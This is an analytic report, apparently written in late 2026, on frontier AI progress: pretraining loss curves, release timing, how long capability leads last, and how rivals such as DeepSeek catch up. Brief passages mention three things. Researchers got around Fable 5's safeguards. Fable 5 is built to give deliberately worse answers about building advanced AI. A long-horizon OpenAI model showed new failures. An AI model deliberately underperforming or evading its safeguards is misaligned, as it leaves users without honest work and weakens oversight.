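Like Epoch AI's fit to the capability index, this fit cannot represent a jump, so a single drop in loss during the summer would also appear as a steeper slope from early in the year. There is some sign of such a drop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as putting GPT-5.5, from April, about level with GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 in November. If GPT-5.2 was at about 0.90, about four-fifths of the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra came after GPT-5.5.

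The sevenfold figure also depends on how slow the years before 2026 were, since the loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less, and the 2026 rate is at most twice that.

### Why did the loss stand still while models improved?

Kaplan set the losses of OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI:

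| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

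The loss doesn't reflect these gains because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, on a task where the model has to predict each token without first writing out any reasoning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the loss. He thinks pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning in March 2023, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models until 18 months later. If he is right, OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 drawing out abilities its base models already had, and those gains would eventually have run out without better pretraining. The loss figures cannot show whether reinforcement learning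 drew out old abilities or created new ones. Either way, the capability index could keep rising for years while the loss stayed almost flat.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. That probably understates progress in pretraining, because a loss curve doesn't show when researchers reach the same loss with a cheaper model. GPT-4o, for example, reached about the same loss as GPT-4, though OpenAI built it to be cheaper and faster.

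In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss fell faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index. Kaplan's figures also show capability rising more slowly, by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and about 17 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, although nearly all the fall in loss came in the second period. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is therefore poor evidence that its models are improving faster. It could still be an early sign that they will, if post-training takes as long to exploit the new base models as it did with GPT-4.

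### Could the shape be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, worries that it is. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A small test set is likely to distort the level of the loss curve more than its shape, because every model is tested on the same text, and easy text lowers the loss for all of them. But the text might favor newer models, for example because it uses a programming library that became common only after the older models were trained. In a small sample, one such feature could noticeably lower the newer models' average loss.

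Testing on code raises a similar problem. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, their loss on its codebase would fall faster than their loss on prose. Pachocki says the company relies most on these numbers, but he concedes that code is a poor proxy for the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Plotting the same models' loss on prose would show whether the bend is general.

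OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same file. A model that predicts the file as well as before would have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the flat stretch would hide a real improvement. The change cannot explain the fall in 2026, however, unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

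Other technical choices can also change the loss. Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, include how a developer reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) near the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. He raises them because a developer subject to a limit on loss could use them to make its loss look worse while barely harming the finished product. But developers also change these things between generations for ordinary reasons, which makes any loss curve less reliable over several years.

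### Anthropic's curve bends less

The dates in this table are release dates or, for the unreleased models, the dates they became available internally. Most of the figures come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
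| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

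机器之心 describes a marked steepening in 2026, but the size of any steepening depends on which models are counted. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If only public models are counted, the curve hardly bends after Mythos Preview.

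If the later period ends with the newest unreleased model, the loss fell by about 0.042 a year, twice the earlier rate. But that period runs from a public release date to an internal one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held Mythos back from February. If the period starts in February instead, the loss fell by about 0.033 a year, some 1.5 times the earlier rate.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, and Anthropic's between one and two times as fast. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and it found no comparable change for OpenAI. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining loss alone determines how fast capability improves.

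The unreleased models also show how much release dates can distort a loss curve. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased model whose loss was within 0.001 of that of Fable 5.2, which it released in November. The August model scored 3.6 points lower on the index, so the two were not equally capable, but the pretraining progress was about three months old when it reached customers.

### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared directly

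According to Faisal, Kaplan cautions that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Anthropic's highest figure, 0.313 for Claude 1 in early 2023, is below OpenAI's lowest, 0.732 for its unreleased November model, but this does not mean Claude 1 had the better base model.

The choice of unit alone can greatly change the reported loss. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.90 per token equals 0.225 per character. The text also matters. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, and a model trained mostly on code will do better on a code test than an equally capable one trained mostly on prose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a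 low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Comparing each company's later rate with its own earlier rate removes the difference in units but not the difference in text. Each text has its own floor (the irreducible loss in the scaling law), and a curve flattens as it nears that floor. Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's warning that OpenAI does not know the floor for its data, and that smaller reductions near the floor will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Anthropic's curve could be less steep partly because its models are closer to the floor of their test.

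For a fair comparison, both companies would have to run their base models on the same text, which neither had trained on, and report the error per character. Pachocki hopes developers can find such methods once they agree to be open about their figures.

### Three explanations for the fall in 2026

If the fall is real, it may be because AI systems sped up OpenAI's research, the company used more computing power, or it released the results of earlier pretraining work all at once. More than one of these may have contributed.

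Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI, in a footnote, attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR judged that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, partly because of how long that speed-up had lasted. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not have kept it going for so long. OpenAI's faster fall had lasted nine months at most by November, so a one-off cause is easier to believe there.

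The computing power needed for the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 depends on the floor, which is unknown. In the scaling law described earlier, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If the same rate holds for OpenAI's code and its methods stayed the same, the fall would take about 11 times the computing power with a floor of 0.50, or about 100 times with a floor of 0.65. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual step between earlier GPT generations at roughly 100 times, so one ordinary generation of scaling could account for the whole fall.

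OpenAI had put off that step. GPT-5 used less pretraining computing power than GPT-4.5, which Transformer attributes to researchers finding cheaper ways to improve models and to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run on the old trend would have tied up at least 200,000, probably more, for months. More chips would have made a larger run feasible by 2026. But a company can lower its models' loss without runs of that size. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a tenth of what Transformer says GPT-5 would have needed to stay on trend. He credits rapid progress in algorithms.

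The third explanation comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who points out in *gw's Shortform* that the break in METR's plot falls close to a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before, and that once it solved those problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use the computing power that had accumulated. gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so several overlapping scale-ups could fit in that time.

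gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. Reports from the time support part of the story. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed press accounts that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, codenamed Orion, had improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The loss figures fit as well. Averaged over the standstill and the fall together, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year, no more than half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some slowing is normal as a loss approaches its floor, but over the whole period OpenAI's pretraining did not progress unusually fast.

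If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog of delayed scale-ups is used up. There was no sign of that by November, when the unreleased model's loss was already 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about ten weeks of progress at METR's steeper rate. Pachocki instead expects progress to speed up. He thinks AI-driven research could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027.

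## Why do releases come in lumps even when research advances steadily?

If gw is right about Spud, two years of delayed work on pretraining reached OpenAI's models within a few months. Something similar happens on a smaller scale with most models, because each stage of the work, from building a new data centre to launching the model, runs on its own schedule.

### From data centre to launch

New computing power arrives in large blocks. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, had computing power equal to about 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2025 and 250,000 in December. It stayed at that level for five months, then doubled to 510,000 in May 2026. The largest site in November 2026, New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,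 2026* (2026). That is more power than the city of San Diego draws on average. Worldwide supply grows more evenly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Doubling the computing power at one site doesn't necessarily produce a jump in ability. A company can divide a data centre among several jobs or spread one training run over several sites. Under the scaling law described earlier, doubling computing power removes only about 12% of the excess loss if methods stay the same. Outsiders can also see new capacity being built. Epoch AI finds that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, and it uses satellite images to track their cooling equipment during that time.

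Pretraining is a long block of work that a developer cannot easily split into launches. Leaked figures cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Training times at the frontier have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates, but at some point a longer run stops being worthwhile. If the run has to end on a given date, it can last longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and methods. Let *g* be the combined rate at which chips and methods improve. A run of length *d* then delivers effective computation in proportion to

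*d* × *e*^(−*gd*),

which is highest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the growth in computing power per dollar at 1.35 times. That makes *g* about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months, a limit that Epoch AI expected developers to reach around 2027. If algorithms improved 6 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to 5.7 months. Faster research should therefore favour shorter runs and more frequent base models.

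Post-training is easier to repeat than pretraining. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet within eight months, and their identical pretraining losses suggest that it built all three on one base model. Much of the work never reaches customers. Epoch AI describes the final training run as the last step of a long exploration, in which companies run experiments at various sizes, generate training data and train models they never release.

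Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. Testing can lengthen the wait. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but moved it to July after business customers found problems with its reasoning and coding, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

The company then chooses a date, partly for commercial reasons. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who says that developers time releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to list their shares within a year, which gives them another reason to release new models regularly.

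### How steady progress becomes a staircase

Launch dates alone can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose two companies' best internal models both improve by 1.25 points a month. If one company launches its latest model every two months and the other every eight, the first company's customers see steps of 2.5 points and the second's see steps of 10.

Real launches are irregular, so the simulation below varies the intervals but keeps their averages the same. Company A launches in months 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17, 18, 20, 23 and 24. Company B launches in months 5, 17 and 24.

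| Month | Best internal model | A's public model | B's public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.75 | 101.25 | 100 |
| 7 | 108.75 | 107.5 | 106.25 |
| 11 | 113.75 | 111.25 | 106.25 |
| 16 | 120 | 117.5 | 106.25 |
| 17 | 121.25 | 121.25 | 121.25 |
| 22 | 127.5 | 125 | 121.25 |
| 24 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

All of B's models lie exactly on the line of 1.25 points a month, so none is a jump, even though the launch in month 17 looks like a breakthrough. A's steps never exceed 3.75 points, a difference that is hard to distinguish from measurement error on an index like the ECI.

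B's public record would look the same if its researchers had made no progress for eleven months after the first launch and then gained 15 points in the twelfth. Only unreleased versions could show whether progress was steady or sudden, which is why METR's data on Anthropic's held-back models were useful.

Competition can smooth the public frontier. If four equally capable companies each released a model every eight months, staggered two months apart, they would raise the frontier by 2.5 points every two months. This may partly explain why records on the ECI have come in such small steps since o1.

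The smoothing fails if companies release models at about the same time. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The investor Tomasz Tunguz finds that the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, rises in steps of three to five points about every quarter, with smaller gains in between.

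### GPT-5 and the meaning of a version number

People also judge a launch by the model's name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Each earlier GPT generation had used far more computing power than the one before, so the name GPT-5 gave people reason to expect another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier, but at most 3.2 points higher than the previous record. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names, such as o1 and o3. If it had called o1 "GPT-5", the new generation would have arrived in December 2024, about 16 or 17 points above GPT-4, without any change in the models.

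How large a jump customers saw also depended on which models they had used before. GPT-5 combined quick answers and longer reasoning in one system that chose between them, and OpenAI offered it to everyone. Someone who had never selected a reasoning model got several releases' worth of progress at once, while a regular user of o3 got much less.

Even a small improvement can feel like a jump if it makes a task possible. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point. He described them as incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable.

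### More launches, but not as many new flagships

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) finds that the major developers together made a frontier launch every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in the first part of 2026. More companies at the frontier could explain part of this change. Three companies that each launch every 90 days produce a launch every 30 days, and nine produce one every 10. The frontier on the ECI kept rising at about 14 points a year, so the average rise per launch was about half a point in 2025 and a third of a point in 2026.

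*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models from four US companies in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Its lists of OpenAI and Google models match those totals, and TecAdmin confirms the dates of their five November launches from the companies' announcements.

But 44 is a count of products. Six of Google's 11 models belong to its smaller Flash series, and eight of OpenAI's 14 belong to smaller or cheaper lines. The delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro is not on the list. Counts like this can also include the same model twice. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are one model with different safeguards.

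Sullivan reached a similar conclusion in September. Anthropic had gone from one flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days in the second, while OpenAI had slowed slightly, from 46 days to 51. But the time between completely new flagships had hardly changed at either company. Many releases repackaged an earlier advance. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, offered some of GPT-6 Astra's improvements at higher speed and lower cost.

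Such releases still affect what people can do with AI, because a cheaper model can bring an ability to many more customers without advancing the frontier. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 matched its flagship, Fable 5.1, on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

### What builds up behind a delayed launch

While a company holds a model back, the gap in capability between its internal and public models can widen for months and then close in one launch. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic held Mythos back from February 2026 and began a strictly limited rollout in early April. Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June. At 1.25 ECI points a month, four months of progress comes to 5 points, so the delay alone could explain Fable 5's lead of almost 5 points over Anthropic's previous model, though the match doesn't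 prove it. Cancelling a release on safety grounds can have the same effect, because the next launch includes the progress from both.

In some fields, the launch of Fable 5 still left most customers behind the organisations with access to the restricted Mythos 5. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 refuses questions about security, biology and chemistry, and is designed to give worse answers about building advanced AI.

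The capability available to the public can even fall. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. AI Central reports that customers lost access for 19 days. A chart of record scores would not show this drop, because a record stays on the chart after a company withdraws the model.

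Different groups can also get access to a new frontier model at different times. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about twenty partners that the US government had vetted, and planned to release it to everyone weeks later. An executive order of 2 June allowed developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

### Does frequent release make progress easier to absorb?

OpenAI has argued that research advances steadily. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive in a single sudden jump. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

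The two views lead to different safety policies. If a jump is coming, a company can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to require. OpenAI says this was its approach to GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld. If progress is continuous, people can learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. OpenAI therefore favours iterative deployment, releasing successive systems and learning from how people use and misuse them. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are relatively low.

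The simulation gives the argument some support, since A's customers never face more than 3.75 points of change at once and B's face up to 15. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who was closely involved in the GPT-2 launch, disputed the company's account of its own history. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment with GPT-2, because it released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. If he is right, a company can release models gradually and still treat each one with great caution.

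*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI treats "continuous" as if it meant slow. The reply gives one author's view and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. It points out that progress is continuous if it follows the trend one would extrapolate from the past, however steep that trend is. Being able to predict a steep change would not make it manageable, and OpenAI itself expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years. It thinks the result will probably differ more from today's world than today's does from the 1500s.

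Frequent launches don't slow progress either. In the simulation, both companies improve by 15 points a year. If a government takes a year to write rules for the current model, the frontier will have moved about 15 points by the time the rules take effect, whether in two releases or six.

The MIRI reply also questions how much people can learn from weaker systems. In 2023, OpenAI said its methods for controlling AI relied on human supervision and would not work on systems much smarter than people. So experience with today's models may be least useful for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones.

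A 2026 episode offers some evidence for both sides. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as support for iterative deployment. Real use did expose the failures, but OpenAI found them without a public launch.

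OpenAI also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. The public would still see ordinary improvements in small steps, but the most dangerous abilities could accumulate unseen until OpenAI judged them safe to release or another company launched a model that had them.

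## How long does a lead last, and how do others catch up?

Since GPT-4, the best public model has kept first place on the ECI for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 itself had the longest lead, at 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest, at 98 days.

These figures track models, so a model also loses the lead when its own maker releases something better, as when GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. The Decoder took Epoch AI's count to mean that the lead had changed hands 17 times by June 2026, but the lead passed from one company to another about ten times up to June and once more in September. The table shows the changes since the first reasoning models.

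| New leader | Model | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | shared by October |

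OpenAI led for 590 of the 635 days before Fable 5 came out. Seven of its ten records in that time beat another OpenAI model. So the seven-week median mostly reflects how often OpenAI replaced its own models, and is a poor measure of how fast rivals caught up.

By October 2026 the lead was harder to assign. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at 169, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. In November new versions from the same two companies took over the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

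### Does a short lead mean a small one?

The gaps at these changes of lead are small. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro by 3.0 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal about two and a half months and one month of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval, from 158.4 to 170.3, is much wider than either gap.

One model may be better than another even if their intervals overlap, because some of the error may affect both in the same way. For example, if Epoch AI has misjudged how hard the newest benchmarks are, it will misplace all the top models together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method for comparing models directly, which is necessary to support a claim that one leads.

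Re-estimating the index has changed who led. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, so Anthropic never took the lead in June. ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which put Anthropic ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February 2026 in one edition but never led in another. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, but acknowledges that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

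A short lead can still be large, though. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026, it was 5.0 points ahead of the best public model from any other company, Claude Opus 4.7. At the usual rate, that gap would take more than four months to close. Anthropic closed it in 47 days by releasing Fable 5. But Anthropic had been holding back the closely related Mythos since February, so GPT-5.5 Pro may not have been ahead of Anthropic's best unreleased model in April.

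### One lead or several?

A single index can also hide separate leads in different fields. Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to.

GPT-6 Astra led the general index at its launch, scoring 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. For someone buying AI only for programming, Anthropic was therefore about two and a half months ahead in the week OpenAI took the general lead.

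The two models also lead on different tests. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra beat Fable 64.6% to 52.6% on a test of scientific computing, but Fable beat Astra 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that in October no model led all nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of them, a test of command-line work, although it was 12 points behind the leader overall.

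### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, but not all Chinese models are open-weight, since Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models from any country trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points in the first months of 2026. The table adds three later models.

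| Models | Date | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, average | 2023 – December 2025 | 7 | |
| Open-weight, average | From January 2026 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Chinese, closed) | May 2026 | 6 | 8.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | June 2026 | 7 | 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight), cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 | 11 |

The lags for Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 are measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading model to score higher than either. The last row comes from Mantell and Stewart, who warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests.

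A four-month lag does not seem to match an 8-point gap, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Part of the reason is that the frontier rises in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. The closed frontier had passed that level five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost 2 points higher. Measuring the lag from Gemini 3 Pro's release leaves out those extra points, but the gap includes them. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and widened the gap from 6.1 points to 7.8, but the lag hardly changed.

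Both figures may make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight falls on private questions or hidden answers. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model then grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The leader was 26 points ahead of the best model that people could already download.

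These are not ECI points, so the same rule can't convert them into months. The change also doesn't prove that the old scores were inflated, because the new version also gives more weight to agents that carry out long tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. In either case, a seven-month lag on public tests may mean a longer lag in real work.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

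Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a follower can nearly match a leading model with far less computing power. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 after about 6.6 × 10²⁵ training operations, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 less than six months later with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as much. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, ordinary progress over that time would cut the requirement by a factor of only 1.7. Error in the GPT-5 estimate or tuning to benchmarks may explain some of the remaining factor of about seven.

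Rivals catch up partly because developers share chip suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Anthropic trains on chips from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor. A leader can buy more hardware than its rivals, but it seldom has a generation of chips to itself for long. Shared suppliers are a better explanation for why the large American companies stay close together than for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, because US export rules keep the best chips from Chinese developers.

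Published methods spread more widely. For example, DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling law, so every rival could read it. Leading companies now publish much less, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report show.

Methods also spread when researchers change employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025, after a weak launch of its Llama 4 models, Meta recruited researchers from several rivals with very large pay offers. Llama 4 Scout had scored 130.5 on the ECI, more than 13 points behind the leader. Meta's Muse Spark, released a year after Scout, scored 154.6 and was 3.3 points behind. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the new researchers helped Meta catch up, because Scout was one of Meta's smaller models and Meta also spent heavily on computing power.

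Finally, a rival can learn a lot just by seeing that something works. Research managers spend much of their budget on ideas that fail. Once another company demonstrates a result, they can put more people and chips on the approach that seems to have produced it, even if they have to work out the details themselves.

### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI's reasoning models are an example of several of these mechanisms. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published charts showing that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. It did not publish the training method. It also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

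DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online about ten weeks after OpenAI released its September models. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper describing the method. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, about 3 points above OpenAI's September models and about 3 points below the full o1.

The central method was simpler than many researchers had expected. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one and gives it a reward *r*. Each answer's advantage is then

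advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer success is, the harder the update pushes toward it. Starting from its base model V3, DeepSeek used this method to train an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to DeepSeek's paper.

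DeepSeek had published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it did not need OpenAI's method. But o1 gave it evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning would work and perhaps, as OpenAI later alleged, some training data.

Investors reacted to R1 more strongly than its score would suggest. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, losing almost $600 billion of market value. Many traders had concluded that developers would need fewer chips, partly because DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost less than $6 million. But that figure covered only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it. These traders were also wrong about demand, since chip sales kept growing fast.

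Rival developers had more reason to be alarmed by DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 and let people without a subscription use it. OpenAI had announced the model in December, so the launch was not a response to R1, though the price may have been. This cheaper model scored 141.0, higher than DeepSeek's best model.

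The lag between public releases also understated OpenAI's actual lead. When DeepSeek released R1 in January, it matched what OpenAI had been selling in September, but OpenAI had already shown results from an early version of o3 a month before. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored 146.8 on the same edition of the index, more than 7 points above R1.

### How much does distillation explain?

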